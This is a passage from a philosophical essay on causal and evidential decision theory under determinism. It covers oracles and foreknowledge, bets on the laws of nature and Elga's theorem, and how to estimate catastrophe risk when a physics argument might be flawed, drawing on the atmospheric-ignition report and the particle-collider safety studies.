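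Kment could reply that a large gain deserves attention even if it depends on a small chance of predetermination, which is how his theory treats other uncertain possibilities. But this reply will satisfy only those who already think a determinist should take one box. Many causal decision theorists are compatibilists who think determinism makes no difference to the case for taking both. Sandgren and Williamson's theory also recommends taking both at every value of *d*, since the payoffs depend only on what is in the box.

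### News from the future

Someone who could see the future would provide another kind of certainty that doesn't depend on knowing a law. Gallow calls information about a future event "foreknowledge" when the event itself caused the information. The source, which Gallow calls the oracle, might be a time traveller, a crystal ball or a prophetic dream. Gallow reports that Lewis thought decisions made with foreknowledge were "much more problematic for decision theory than the Newcomb problems".

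Sandgren and Williamson leave open whether an agent should exclude outcomes because of what an oracle says. The answer depends on what the oracle's statement is about. In one of Gallow's examples, someone is about to toss a fair coin, and a $50 ticket pays $150 if the coin lands heads. An oracle says the coin will land tails.

The agent shouldn't buy the ticket. But if CDT uses the coin's objective chances, as Lewis's version does, the ticket is worth 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × (−50) = 25, whatever the oracle says. Jack Spencer responds that if the agent believes the oracle knows the result, it should think the chance of tails is no longer 50%. Gallow thinks the chance stays the same, but that the agent shouldn't use it to work out what would happen if it bought the ticket. Buying a ticket has no effect on the coin, so the agent should hold the result fixed, as people do when they say they would have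 won if they had bought the winning lottery ticket. Since the agent is certain of tails, the ticket is worth −50.

On this account, "heads" and "tails" are proper states, and the news reduces the agent's credence in the whole heads column to zero, so the agent doesn't need to exclude any single cell. Kment's theory gives the same result because how the coin lands is a fact about the future that the decision doesn't affect. Neither approach needs a law that forbids heads.

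The situation is different when the agent's choice influences what the oracle foresees. In a case that Gallow calls the pauper's problem, a poor soldier can spend their life savings on armour before a battle. The chance of survival is 90% with armour and 10% without it. Survival is worth 100 and keeping the savings is worth 10.

| | Survives | Dies |
|---|---|---|
| Buys armour | 100 | 0 |
| Goes without | 110 | 10 |

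Before the soldier hears any news, buying armour is worth 90 and going without is worth 20. An oracle then tells them that they will survive. If the soldier excludes both outcomes in which they die, buying armour is worth 100 and going without is worth 110, so they should keep their money.

Gallow calls this way of thinking fatalistic. The soldier knows that they will survive, but doesn't know that they will survive *whatever they do*. If they buy the armour, it will probably be what saves them, and the oracle will have foreseen that. Excluding the possibility of dying without armour would then remove the reason to buy it, even though buying it helps to make the prophecy true. Under Gallow's preferred version of CDT, the soldier should buy the armour if they are more than 20% confident that they will buy it, and save the money if they are less confident than that. Gallow regards this sensitivity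 to the soldier's own predictions as a fault in CDT, and thinks the soldier should buy the armour in either case.

A law that ruled out dying without armour would justify the soldier in not buying any, because the law would hold whether or not they bought it. The oracle has only reported how the battle actually ends. If the oracle is a time traveller, even the report is a result of the battle, though the soldier hears it beforehand. The report is then not an unaffected fact in Kment's sense, so his principle doesn't require the soldier to hold it fixed.

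Gallow's version of CDT sometimes gives counterintuitive results. Suppose an agent must toss either a black coin or a white one. The black coin lands heads two times in three, and tossing it wins $90 on heads and loses $90 on tails. The white coin lands tails two times in three, and tossing it wins and loses nothing. An oracle says that the coin the agent tosses will land tails. If the agent excludes heads, the black coin is worth −90 and the white coin is worth 0. In Gallow's version of CDT, the black coin is worth 30 − 120*b*, where *b* is the agent's credence that it will toss the black coin. On this theory, an agent that is nearly sure it will toss the white coin should therefore toss the black one instead.

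Gallow defends the comparison behind this advice. If the agent tosses the white coin, the prophecy was about the white coin, and the agent has passed up a favourable bet on the black one. But an agent that trusts the oracle completely and tosses the black coin is certain to lose $90. People object to Bet 1 in Betting on the Past for the same reason, though here the agent could win without breaking a law. Someone who dislikes Bet 1 because it is certain to lose should dislike the black coin just as much. Only someone who objects to Bet 1 because winning would break a law can treat the two cases differently.

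### Holding the prophecy fixed

Some philosophers have changed CDT to give foreknowledge a special role. Gallow tests a proposal by Christopher Hitchcock on a case with two Christmas presents, one for the agent and one for the agent's sister. One present contains a toy and the other a lump of coal, and the agent is about to put a sticker on one of them. An oracle says that the present with the sticker will turn out to contain the toy.

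Under Hitchcock's proposal, the agent first supposes that it takes an option, then accounts for the prophecy. If the toy is worth 100 and the coal 0, putting the sticker on its own present is worth 100 and putting it on its sister's is worth 0. Excluding the two combinations that contradict the prophecy gives the same result. Under CDT, the options are equally good, because a sticker doesn't change what is in a present.

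Gallow supports CDT by imagining that the sister has the sticker, wants the agent to have the toy, and values this at $100. On Hitchcock's view, she should pay $90 to put the sticker on the agent's present. If the agent had already looked inside and seen the toy, it would think she was wasting her money. Huw Price would disagree, because he thinks such cases support a subjectivist theory of causation, on which an agent has causal control over past events that correlate with its choice. On that theory, the sticker helps to bring about the gift, so the agent has a causal reason to put it on its own present. But people who accept this have extended the agent's influence into the past, so they no longer have a reason to exclude anything.

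Another proposal, from Stern, is that the agent should hold its foreknowledge fixed whichever option it considers. Suppose that smoking causes cancer only by blackening the lungs, and an oracle tells someone that their lungs will blacken. Stern concludes that they may as well smoke. Gallow objects that if nothing else is likely to blacken their lungs, smoking is what will harm them. Deciding not to smoke would give them evidence that the prophecy was false or that they had misremembered it.

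Gallow finds a further problem when the oracle foresees the choice itself. Someone can take either $1 or $100, and an oracle says they will take the $1. They should obviously still take the $100. But if they hold the prophecy fixed, they have to ask what would happen if they took the $100 and also took only the $1, which has no answer. Excluding every outcome that contradicts the prophecy is no better, because it would leave the $1 as the only eligible option.

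Certainty about the laws can lead to the same result. If the agent were certain that the laws and the past determined that it would take the $1, Sandgren and Williamson's theory would also make the $100 ineligible, and Kment's would give it no value. The theories are useful when the agent knows which combinations the laws forbid but not which option they determine it will take. Someone who knew which option the laws determined they would take couldn't deliberate about it as Pereboom's conditions require. But with the oracle, the person can start to take the $100 and reasonably conclude that the prophecy was wrong.

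In Sandgren and Williamson's example, God has foreordained that a gambler will lose, which could be like a law or like a prediction. If God has decreed the loss and would ensure it whatever the gambler did, the decree works like a law and the gambler can disregard the prize. If God has merely foreseen the loss, the gambler is in the same position as someone who has heard it predicted by an oracle, and should ask whether the loss depends on how they bet.

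## When the bet is on the laws themselves

Besides Betting on the Past, Ahmed's main case against CDT is Betting on the Laws, in which the scientist bets on whether a theory states the laws. The scientist is 99% sure of a deterministic theory L, cares only about being right, and has to endorse or deny L in a paper. Endorsing L came out ahead, by 0.99 to 0.01, because the columns of the table were "L" and "not L". That is surely the right ranking, but a causal decision theorist who accepts Lewis's account of counterfactuals can't use those columns. On that account, the scientist could have chosen differently only if a small miracle had occurred first, so whether L is true depends on the choice.

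### How denial comes out ahead

Suppose L is true and the scientist is going to endorse it. L and the past then entail the endorsement. If the scientist had denied L instead, the past would have been the same until just before the choice, and then something would have violated L. L would therefore have been false and the denial right. Now suppose L is true and the scientist is going to deny it. Endorsing L would have required a violation of L, so the endorsement would have been wrong.

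| What is actually the case | If they endorsed L | If they denied L |
|---|---|---|
| L is true and they endorse it | Right | Right |
| L is true and they deny it | Wrong | Wrong |
| L is false whatever they do | Wrong | Right |

Williamson and Sandgren also consider a stranger case, in which L is false but would have been true if the scientist had endorsed it. The scientist must then be denying L, and is right to do so. So whenever endorsing L would be right, denying it would be right too, and the scientist's credence that denying would be right must be at least as high as their credence that endorsing would be. CDT therefore permits denial. McNamara adds that CDT requires it if the scientist has any credence that L is false whatever they do.

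Let *e* be the scientist's credence that they will endorse L, and suppose that whether they endorse L is independent of whether L is true. Endorsing is worth 0.99*e* and denying is worth 0.99*e* + 0.01. At *e* = 0.5, the values are 0.495 and 0.505. Whatever *e* is, denying is worth more by 0.01, the scientist's credence that L is false. More evidence for L shrinks this difference but never makes endorsing worth more.

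Kment locates the mistake by asking how CDT ranks the options on the assumption that L is true. Endorsing should then be worth 1 and denying 0, but CDT never ranks endorsing above denying, even on that assumption.

In *Decision-making under determinism*, Schwarz imagines a scientist explaining such a choice to a colleague. The scientist has raised a hand to reject L, and the colleague asks whether the scientist doesn't accept L, given all the evidence. The scientist would have to answer that they do believe L, but L would have been false if they hadn't raised their hand, so they had no way to signal the truth. The colleague is unlikely to find this answer satisfying.

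The problem arises even without doubt about the laws. In a case of Gallow's, an agent is certain that the laws are deterministic and that no miracle occurs. One bet pays $10 if there is no miracle and nothing if there is one. The other pays $1 if there is no miracle and $11 if there is one. Whichever bet the agent takes, it thinks there would have been a miracle if it had taken the other. If it takes the first, it gets $10 but thinks the second would have paid $11. If it takes the second, it gets $1 but thinks the first would have paid nothing. CDT therefore recommends the second bet either way, although the agent is certain that it pays only $1.

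Ahmed argues that the problem isn't limited to Lewis's account of counterfactuals. He compares a world where the scientist endorses L with one where they deny it but all the particular facts outside their influence are the same. If the endorsement is right, L is true in the first world and must be false in the second, which has the same past but a different choice. The denial is then right as well. Denying therefore does at least as well in every such comparison, and Ahmed thinks any theory worth calling causal must permit such an option. His comparison holds fixed the particular facts but not the laws, which the scientist can't influence either. Under determinism, no two possible worlds where the scientist chooses differently can match in both.

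### Why excluding outcomes doesn't help

Under Selective Causal Decision Theory, the scientist has nothing to exclude, because they don't know which conclusion L determines they will write. The theory therefore gives the same advice as CDT, and whether that advice is good depends on which counterfactuals CDT uses.

Williamson and Sandgren conclude that causal decision theorists need two separate repairs. One must keep the laws fixed while the agent compares its options, and the other must stop the agent from pursuing outcomes it knows to be impossible. The first repair alone would make Betting on the Past a harder problem for CDT, because a causal decision theorist could no longer object that P might depend on the choice, and CDT would then recommend Bet 1.

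### Elga's theorem

Elga proves that a better account of supposition can't solve the problem for causal decision theory if the theory must also support two-boxing in a particular Newcomb problem. His proof uses two decisions.

In the first case, Betting on the Laws, the agent has a credence above 1/2 in a deterministic theory D, and either endorses D by raising its hand or denies D by keeping it down. Elga stipulates that D's laws have no exceptions, because otherwise D might still be true if a miracle occurred.

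In the second, Newcomb on the Past, the agent has the same options and credences but different preferences. H is again the proposition that the state of the world at the first moment of 1900, together with D, entails that the agent raises its hand. The truth of H is worth *M* to the agent, and keeping its hand down is worth *T*.

| | H | Not H |
|---|---|---|
| Raises its hand | *M* | 0 |
| Keeps it down | *M* + *T* | *T* |

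If *M* is 1,000,000 and *T* is 1,000, these are the payoffs in Newcomb's problem, with H being true corresponding to the million being in the opaque box. The agent can't influence whether H is true, and keeping its hand down is better by *T* either way.

Elga shows that these three claims can't all be true:

- *Bet*: the first decision is possible, and the agent should endorse D.
- *Two-box*: the second decision is possible, and the agent should keep its hand down.
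- *Suppositional*: some theory gives both answers by valuing each option as the average utility of its possible results, weighted by their probabilities on the supposition that the agent takes the option.

"Supposition" here means any way of turning the agent's credences into new probabilities that add up to 1 and make it certain that the agent takes the option. EDT, Lewis's theory and most other versions of CDT use supposition in this sense.

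A theory of this kind uses the same probabilities in both decisions because the agent has the same credences in both. Six of these probabilities are unknown.

| Supposition | H and D | H, not D | D, not H | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raises its hand | *a* | *b* | 0 | *c* |
| Keeps it down | 0 | *d* | *e* | *f* |

The two zeros follow from the definition of H. If H and D are both true, the agent raises its hand, and if D is true and H is false, it doesn't.

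In Betting on the Laws, endorsing D is right with probability *a*, and denying it is right with probability *d* + *f*. *Bet* therefore requires

*d* + *f* < *a*

In Newcomb on the Past, raising the hand is worth *M*(*a* + *b*). Keeping it down is worth *Md* + *T*, since *d*, *e* and *f* add up to 1. *Two-box* therefore requires

*M*(*a* + *b*) < *Md* + *T*

or, equivalently, *a* + *b* − *d* < *T*/*M*. This has to hold however small *T* is compared with *M*, so *a* + *b* − *d* can't be positive. That means *a* is at most *d* − *b*. Together with the first inequality, this gives *d* + *f* < *d* − *b*, and so *f* + *b* < 0. But probabilities can't be negative.

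The conflict arises because H can be true while the agent keeps its hand down only if D is false. Two-boxing is justified only if H is at least as probable on the supposition that the agent keeps its hand down as on the supposition that it raises it. But if the agent keeps its hand down, all of H's probability falls in worlds where D is false, and so where denying D is right.

Suppose the agent has credence 0.9 in D and 0.5 in H, and treats D and H as independent. If D is false, H has the same truth value whichever option the agent takes. The table compares the miracle account with one on which the laws stay the same and the past differs.

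| Account and supposition | H and D | H, not D | D, not H | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miracle: raises its hand | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Miracle: keeps it down | 0 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Same laws: raises its hand | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Same laws: keeps it down | 0 | 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.05 |

On the miracle account, H has a probability of 0.5 whether or not the agent raises its hand, so the agent takes two boxes. But denying D is worth more than endorsing it (0.55 versus 0.45). If the laws stay the same instead, endorsing D is worth more than denying it (0.9 versus 0.1). But H then has a probability of 0.95 if the agent raises its hand and 0.05 if it doesn't, so the agent takes one box whenever *T* is less than 0.9*M*.

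### What each assumption costs to give up

Someone might reject *Bet* by saying that the agent's choice influences the laws. Elga notes that Adam Bales has some sympathy for this idea if, as on a view like Lewis's, laws are regularities in what happens. Otherwise, they have to say that an agent can think D is probably true, be certain that she has no influence over D, and still not be obliged to bet on D. Elga finds little independent appeal in this claim. One could also deny that the case is a genuine decision, but a scientist who has to finish a paper seems to face one.

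Evidential decision theorists already reject *Two-box*. A causal decision theorist who rejects it must give up the dominance argument in a case that meets all the argument's conditions. Kment's theory has this consequence, and so does Selective Causal Decision Theory if the agent is certain of D. The laws then allow raising the hand only if H is true and keeping it down only if H is false, so the options are worth *M* and *T*.

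Rejecting *Suppositional* would allow both verdicts, but it would require a different kind of decision theory. One candidate is Ralph Wedgwood's benchmark theory, which faces proposed counterexamples of its own.

*Decision-making under determinism* gives a reason to reject *Suppositional* that is unrelated to two-boxing. Suppose an agent has strong evidence for L and for a proposition about the early universe which, together with L, entails that the agent lowers its arm. Lowering its arm signals that both are true, and raising it signals that at least one is false. On the supposition that the agent raises its arm, at least one must be false, so its signal is certain to be true. On the supposition that it lowers its arm, its signal might be false. Every suppositional theory, including EDT, therefore recommends raising the arm, but Schwarz thinks the agent should lower it.

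Schwarz's intuition is less secure here than in the simpler bet on L. An agent that raises its arm can't be wrong, whereas a scientist who denies L is probably wrong. Still, it would be strange to reject a conjunction despite excellent evidence for it, just because rejecting it would guarantee that it is false.

### Holding both the past and the laws fixed

One way to leave Elga's framework is to add worlds where something impossible happens. Daniel Nolan had already proposed using such worlds to account for counterfactuals. If someone holding a cup had dropped it, it seems neither the laws of physics nor the big bang would have been different. On Nolan's view, the nearest world where the person drops the cup can have both our laws and our past, even if our laws and past together entail that the person holds on to it.

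Williamson and Sandgren apply this to the scientist. The nearest worlds for both options have our laws, so endorsing L would be right if L is true, and denying it would be right if L is false. "L" and "not L" can therefore be columns in the decision table, and endorsing L is worth 0.99.

They need to stop impossible worlds from making every counterfactual true, so their rule is that, other things being equal, a world with fewer impossibilities is closer to ours. For example, a world where Thomas Hobbes secretly squared the circle is closer than one where every proposition is true. Without this rule, the nearest world where the scientist doesn't endorse L might be one where the scientist also endorses it, and so is right after all.

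This approach can replace the two zeros in Elga's table with nonzero values. With the credences from the example, both rows could be 0.45, 0.05, 0.45 and 0.05. Endorsing D is then worth 0.9 and denying it 0.1. In Newcomb on the Past, keeping the hand down is better by *T*. But the agent needs a utility for a world that contains a contradiction. Williamson and Sandgren base it on which outcome holds there, such as being right about L. That is enough for a scientist who cares about only one thing, but it is less clear what utility to assign if the agent also cares about something the contradiction affects.

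The full theory also treats impossible worlds in two ways. The agent uses them to keep the laws fixed, but disregards an outcome once it knows that the outcome would break a law. The scientist relies on the same kind of worlds that Simone must ignore when she thinks about winning the car. Williamson and Sandgren can say that the scientist, unlike Simone, doesn't know which option is impossible. This difference is real, but it means that learning more about the laws can reverse the advice.

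Williamson and Sandgren's other proposal uses only possible worlds and reinterprets the bet. Perhaps the scientist is endorsing the claim that *the actual world* obeys L, where "the actual world" always refers to ours. If our world obeys L, this claim would still have been true had a miracle led the scientist to deny it. Ahmed words P in the same way. Williamson and Sandgren think this reading is natural because scientists want to know the laws of this world, not those of whichever world would have existed if they had written something else.

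On this reading, a claim about which laws our world obeys is true in every possible world or in none. If credences are spread over possible worlds, the scientist must be either certain that the claim is true or certain that it is false. Williamson and Sandgren therefore need another account of credence.

A critic can also insist that the bet is on L itself. Williamson and Sandgren reply that the scientist then has no coherent decision to make. If L is true and the scientist endorses it, either option would be right. But if the scientist had denied L, L would have been false and endorsing it would usually have been wrong. So "either option would be right" depends on the choice, and a state can't depend on the choice. This reply resembles the No Decision response to Betting on the Past, which Williamson and Sandgren reject. They defend their own reply by saying that nobody has clear intuitions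 about a bet on the laws of whatever world one would end up in. The impossible-worlds version doesn't need this defence, because it gives the same answer on both readings.

Gallow also wants to keep both the past and the laws, and shows what stands in the way. Under determinism, these four claims about a different choice are inconsistent:

- There would have been no miracle.
- The initial conditions of the universe would have been the same.
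- Something that is true would have been false.
- Anything that follows from what would have been the case would also have been the case.

The same initial conditions without a miracle entail everything that actually happens, so by the last claim nothing would have been different. Lewis gives up the first claim. Giving up the third would mean that nothing depends on what anyone chooses, and CDT would then value all options equally. Gallow's account preserves the first two, so if anything depends on our choices, the last claim must be false.

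This gives sensible advice when a bet is only on the laws or only on the initial conditions. In the bet on a miracle, there would be no miracle whichever bet the agent took, so it should take the $10. But Schwarz asks how to calculate an option's value if its consequences don't combine in the usual way. His bet on the conjunction raises this difficulty because its payoff depends on the past and the laws together. Keeping both fixed also seems to leave the $10 prize among the outcomes in Betting on the Past, since the truth of P wouldn't depend on which bet the agent took.

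### Letting the past differ

Cian Dorr prefers to keep the laws fixed and let the past vary. As McNamara presents this view, the past of the nearest worlds differs from ours only in microscopic details. Dorr supports it with an example about Frank, who has devoted his career to defending a true deterministic law, and Nancy, who wrongly believes that the law has exceptions. The miracle account implausibly implies that if someone had put a glass of water on Frank's lectern, Nancy would have been right and Frank's career would have rested on a mistake.

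If the laws don't vary, the scientist can use the columns "L" and "not L" and should endorse L. In the ordinary Newcomb problem, the money in the opaque box is part of large-scale history, so two-boxing is still better.

The same difficulty then arises for bets on the past. In Williamson and Sandgren's Betting on History, a scientist is convinced that determinism is true and nearly sure that the universe was once in an exactly specified state. If this is true and the scientist endorses it, then on Dorr's view the universe would never have been in exactly that state if the scientist had denied it. The denial would therefore have been right too, so CDT again permits the scientist to bet against their own belief.

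Dorr points out that people spend their lives trying to discover the laws, but few care about the exact arrangement of atoms in the past. Elga suggests that someone who takes this approach could tolerate the odd result in Newcomb on the Past because the agent in that case has such eccentric values. Williamson and Sandgren answer that a correct theory never recommends anything irrational, and that causal decision theorists already rely on far-fetched cases such as Newcomb's problem. If they are right, Dorr has replaced a common problem with a rarer one. That may still be an improvement for someone choosing an account of counterfactuals, but it doesn't vindicate CDT.

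### Changing what is fixed from one decision to the next

Elga's proof assumes that the agent has the same credences in both decisions. In *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, Fusco objects that the prizes can change what an agent believes before it acts. In one of her examples, an agent can stay in Hoboken, New Jersey, or take a free bus to Secaucus. A very good predictor has left $10 in Hoboken if she predicted the agent would stay, or $15 in Secaucus if she predicted it would go. If the agent is 75% confident that it will stay, the expected value of staying is $7.50 and that of going is $3.75. As the agent becomes more inclined to stay, it becomes more confident that the money is in Hoboken.

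In another example, a predictor has paid $20 into the agent's bank account if she predicted that it would stay, and $5 is waiting in Secaucus whatever she predicted. This is a Newcomb problem, so going is better by $5 whatever the agent believes. As the agent sets off, it becomes more confident that the predictor hasn't paid the $20. The agent can therefore start both problems with the same credences, stay in one and go in the other, and have different credences by the time it acts.

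Fusco concludes that Elga has shown only that no single set of credences supports both choices at the time of action. An agent could still start with the same credences in Betting on the Laws and Newcomb on the Past, and choose as causal decision theorists want in each. If it faces both at once, adding their payoffs creates a new problem in which keeping its hand down is not always better, so a commitment to two-boxing doesn't settle what it should do.

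However, a shift in beliefs doesn't seem enough to make endorsing D better. The agent can't influence H in either decision. If supposing an option leaves the probability of H unchanged, then *a* + *b* = *d* in Elga's table. The value of denying D, *d* + *f*, is therefore at least as high as the value of endorsing it, *a*. This holds for any credences, including those the agent has when it acts.

Endorsing is better only if the agent keeps the probability of D fixed and lets that of H vary. Under Fusco's rule, supposing an option doesn't change the probabilities of states the agent can't influence. Fusco could apply this rule to D in Betting on the Laws and to H in Newcomb on the Past, since those states determine the payoffs. But then the result comes from changing what the agent holds fixed, and the agent's beliefs don't need to shift.

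McNamara explicitly varies what the agent holds fixed. People already do this in conversation. Whether Caesar would have used nuclear weapons or catapults if he had fought in Korea depends on whether the speakers have modern or ancient weapons in mind. An agent making a decision can hold fixed the answer to a question only if each possible answer is compatible with every option, is outside the agent's influence and determines what each option would yield. For the scientist, the question is whether L is true, so endorsing is worth 0.99.

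In Newcomb on the Past, tables based on H and on D can both meet these conditions, but they favour different options. If McNamara treats this case like Betting on the Past, the agent holds neither answer fixed and follows EDT, so it takes one box. McNamara would then give up *Two-box*. Elga mentions the possibility of holding the laws fixed in the first decision and the past fixed in the second. That would give both verdicts causal decision theorists want, but he sees no obvious rule for decisions that combine the two.

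### Denying a theory one believes

Kment's theory can handle the scientist's choice without a new account of counterfactuals. The value of endorsing L is the scientist's credence in L given that the facts allow them to endorse it, and the value of denying L is their credence that L is false given that the facts allow them to deny it. If L's truth is independent of which options the facts allow, these values are 0.99 and 0.01.

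Kment also describes a case where the two aren't independent. An agent in a room with three blackboards knows that exactly one has a true message on it. A random device decided which one.

| Blackboard | Credence | Is L true? | What the facts allow |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.6 | Yes | Only denying L |
| Second | 0.1 | Yes | Only endorsing L |
| Third | 0.3 | No | Either, with a 1/7 chance of endorsing L |

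The agent's credence in L is 0.7, and neither choice would be evidence for or against L. To evaluate endorsing L, the agent assumes the facts allow it to endorse L, which rules out the first blackboard. L is then true only if the second message is true, so endorsing is worth 0.1/(0.1 + 0.3) = 1/4. To evaluate denying L, the agent rules out the second blackboard, so denying is worth 0.3/(0.6 + 0.3) = 1/3. The agent should therefore deny a theory it thinks is probably true. Under EDT, endorsing is worth 0.7 and denying 0.3, so the agent should endorse L. CDT gives the same values if it uses the columns "L" and "not L".

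Kment finds his verdict plausible on reflection. If the agent supposes that it endorses L, the first message can't be true. The device was three times as likely to select the third blackboard as the second, and the agent's choice has no effect on what the device did, so the third message should remain three times as likely as the second. Under EDT, the second message becomes more likely than the third, because the second guarantees that the agent endorses L while the third makes this improbable. Kment argues that anyone who ignores such evidence in Newcomb's problem should ignore it here too.

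Kment's verdict conflicts with Ahmed's Causal Betting Principle, which requires an agent to bet on the more probable of two propositions if the bets have the same payoffs and the agent has no influence over either proposition. Kment's counterexample is an agent that is certain of determinism and must choose between two bets. It can raise its arm to bet that the past and the actual laws determine that it won't raise it, or keep its arm down to bet that they don't. If the agent thinks the first proposition is more probable, the principle requires it to raise its arm, and it is then certain to lose. Kment would instead compare the probability of each proposition given that the facts allow the agent to bet on it.

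Kment's counterexample is a good objection to the principle as Ahmed states it, but it doesn't show that the agent at the blackboards should deny L. In the counterexample, raising the arm guarantees a loss, whereas endorsing L leaves the agent 70% confident that it is right.

Imagine 1,000 agents in this situation, with the three messages true in proportion to their chances. The first message is true for 600 of them, who wrongly deny L. The second is true for 100, who rightly endorse it. The third is true for the other 300, of whom about 43 wrongly endorse L and 257 rightly deny it. About 70% of those who endorse L are right, compared with about 30% of those who deny it.

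A causal decision theorist can reply that these success rates are misleading, just as one-boxers' success rates are. The 600 who wrongly deny L do so in circumstances that rule out endorsing it. Only the 300 could have either endorsed or denied L, and all of them would be right to deny it.

Nearly everyone accepts a more extreme version of Kment's verdict, which also helps his case. If the second message had no chance of being true, L would rule out the agent's endorsing L, as the physicist friend reports in Williamson and Sandgren's example. Endorsing L could then never be right, however probable L was. The disagreement is about what to do when there is some chance that L determines the agent to endorse it. On Kment's rule, the agent should deny L whenever the square of its credence in the third message is greater than the product of its credences in the other two. If its credences in the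 three messages are 0.89, 0.01 and 0.1, respectively, it should deny L despite being 90% sure that L is true.

So the verdict is defensible only for someone already willing to ignore the evidence that a choice provides. Kment doesn't always ignore that evidence, since his theory agrees with EDT when the agent is certain that something has settled its choice. He rejects Bet 1 because taking it is self-undermining. An agent that follows his rule at the blackboards must deny L while remaining 70% confident that L is true.

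## Ruling out an outcome when the physics may be wrong

Philosophers can stipulate how confident an agent is about the laws, but real people get their confidence from arguments. Someone applies a theory to a situation, builds a model, does a calculation and concludes that an outcome can't happen. Any of these steps can go wrong, so the agent also has to consider how likely the argument is to be wrong.

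### The chance that the argument is flawed

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, imagine a scientific report that puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. They point out that this is only its probability if the report's argument is sound. Let *X* be the catastrophe and *A* the proposition that the argument is sound. Then

*Pr*(*X*) = *Pr*(*X* | *A*) × *Pr*(*A*) + *Pr*(*X* | not *A*) × *Pr*(not *A*)

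Suppose the argument looks very solid, with only a one in a thousand chance of a serious flaw. Suppose also that the catastrophe would be unlikely even then, with a probability of one in a thousand. The two terms are:

- argument sound: 0.000000001 × 0.999, or about one in a billion
- argument flawed: 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million

The total is just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. If the catastrophe happened, the odds would be about a thousand to one that the argument was flawed.

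The formula also applies to a report that the catastrophe is impossible. The first term is then zero, but the second is still one in a million. An agent that relies only on a physical argument therefore can't reasonably be certain that an outcome violates the laws of nature, and the strictest standard for exclusion requires that certainty.

This kind of doubt is easy to put in a decision table. "The argument is sound" and "the argument is flawed" are proper states because the agent's choice doesn't influence either. Neither state determines what the agent will do, so there is no cell to remove, unlike in Betting on the Past. The agent can run a risky experiment in both columns, and the catastrophe has a probability of zero in the column where the argument is sound.

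Ord and colleagues agree that, in general, a flaw can also mean that the true risk is lower than the estimate, but when the estimate is one in a billion, the true risk can be only slightly lower. They also argue that their reasoning doesn't forbid every action. Nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world, but they say that with no plausible mechanism, *not* dropping it seems just as likely to do so, and the two risks cancel.

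They also apply the formula to their own paper. Even if there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and people should take the report's estimate at face value, the probability is 0.9 × one in a billion plus 0.1 × one in a million, or about one in ten million. That is still a hundred times the report's estimate.

### How often scientific arguments fail

Much depends on whether one in a thousand is a realistic chance of a flaw. Ord and colleagues begin with a large database of biomedical papers, of which journals had retracted about 6 in 100,000. A statistical model suggested that the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. They regard this as a lower limit on the rate of serious flaws, because many flawed papers are never retracted.

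They then separate three things that can fail: the background theory, the model that applies it to the case, and the calculation. Their evidence that calculations fail includes dosing errors in about 1–2% of hospital drug administrations, even though lives depend on the arithmetic. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical results contained errors. A standard search algorithm in Java had a bug that went unnoticed for nine years because it appeared only in very large lists.

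Theories fail less often, but their errors can be large. Lord Kelvin calculated from the Earth's heat that the planet was 20 to 40 million years old. Nobody then knew about radioactive decay, which also heats the Earth, so checking the calculation would not have revealed the problem.

These rates are only a rough guide to how often arguments about physical catastrophes are flawed. Most of the statistical errors in the journals were slips in rounding or copying, which often leave a conclusion intact. More people may also check a physics argument about the end of the world than recheck a drug chart. Given this evidence, a one in a billion chance of a flaw is very hard to believe, but we can't determine from it whether the chance for a particular argument is 1 in 100 or 1 in 100,000. We can infer even less about the probability of the catastrophe if the argument is flawed, since a bad argument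 can have a true conclusion.

### Igniting the atmosphere

*Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) reports that at a meeting in Berkeley in 1942, the physicist Edward Teller raised the fear that an atomic bomb could set off a fusion reaction in the air. The bomb's heat would make nitrogen nuclei fuse, and the energy released would heat the surrounding air until its nitrogen fused too. In 1946, a year after the first bomb test, Teller and two colleagues explained in a Los Alamos report why this wouldn't happen.

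The reaction can spread only if the hot air gains energy from fusion faster than it loses energy. Electrons in air this hot radiate energy as they pass close to nuclei, and most of this radiation escapes. *Nuclear physics of Alex Zhao's comment* works through the report's physics and gives its main result, which is that the air loses at least 1.6 times as much energy as it gains at every temperature considered.

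In calculating that margin, Teller and his colleagues deliberately overestimated the danger wherever they were unsure. They assumed that every sufficiently energetic collision between nitrogen nuclei would cause fusion, and that each fusion would release as much energy as the most powerful of the likely reactions. Later measurements suggest that fusion is at most half as likely as they assumed, which would roughly double the margin.

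They had a second argument. To start the reaction, a bomb would have to heat a ball of air 57 metres in radius to billions of degrees. The first bomb fell short of this by a factor of about 100 million.

Exaggerating the numbers protects against errors in the numbers, but not against a process that the model leaves out. The report acknowledges this. Its summary, reprinted in Discover's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, concludes only that no self-sustaining reaction "is likely to be started". Its last page mentions a "distant possibility" that the air could burn in some less simple way, and calls for further work because the argument was complex and lacked a good experimental basis. The report gives no probability that its conclusion is wrong, and one can't be derived from a safety factor of 1.6.

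### Particle colliders

Critics of the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) in New York and the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) near Geneva feared three disasters. A collision might tip empty space into a lower energy state, which would spread at the speed of light. A collision might also create a "strangelet", a clump of exotic matter that converts ordinary matter into more of itself. Or it might create a black hole that swallows the Earth.

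The main argument for safety is that similar collisions have long occurred in nature without catastrophe. Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008) note in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, CERN's official assessment, that some cosmic rays have been striking the Earth for billions of years at higher energies than the LHC can reach. They also strike the Sun, white dwarfs and neutron stars, and these bodies are still there. We can infer what the laws forbid from what hasn't happened, without starting from a theory of those laws, so the argument can work even if physicists' theories of black holes are wrong.

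However, cosmic rays don't reproduce a collider exactly. When a cosmic ray hits a body at rest, the products fly off at great speed, while a head-on collision in a collider can leave slow-moving products that have more time to interact with the Earth. An influential study of RHIC allowed for this by estimating how many strangelets cosmic rays would produce in open space and how many would end up in stars. It put the risk below 2 in a billion per year of operation. Ord and colleagues count about 30 steps in that argument. If each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, more than a million times the study's bound on the risk.

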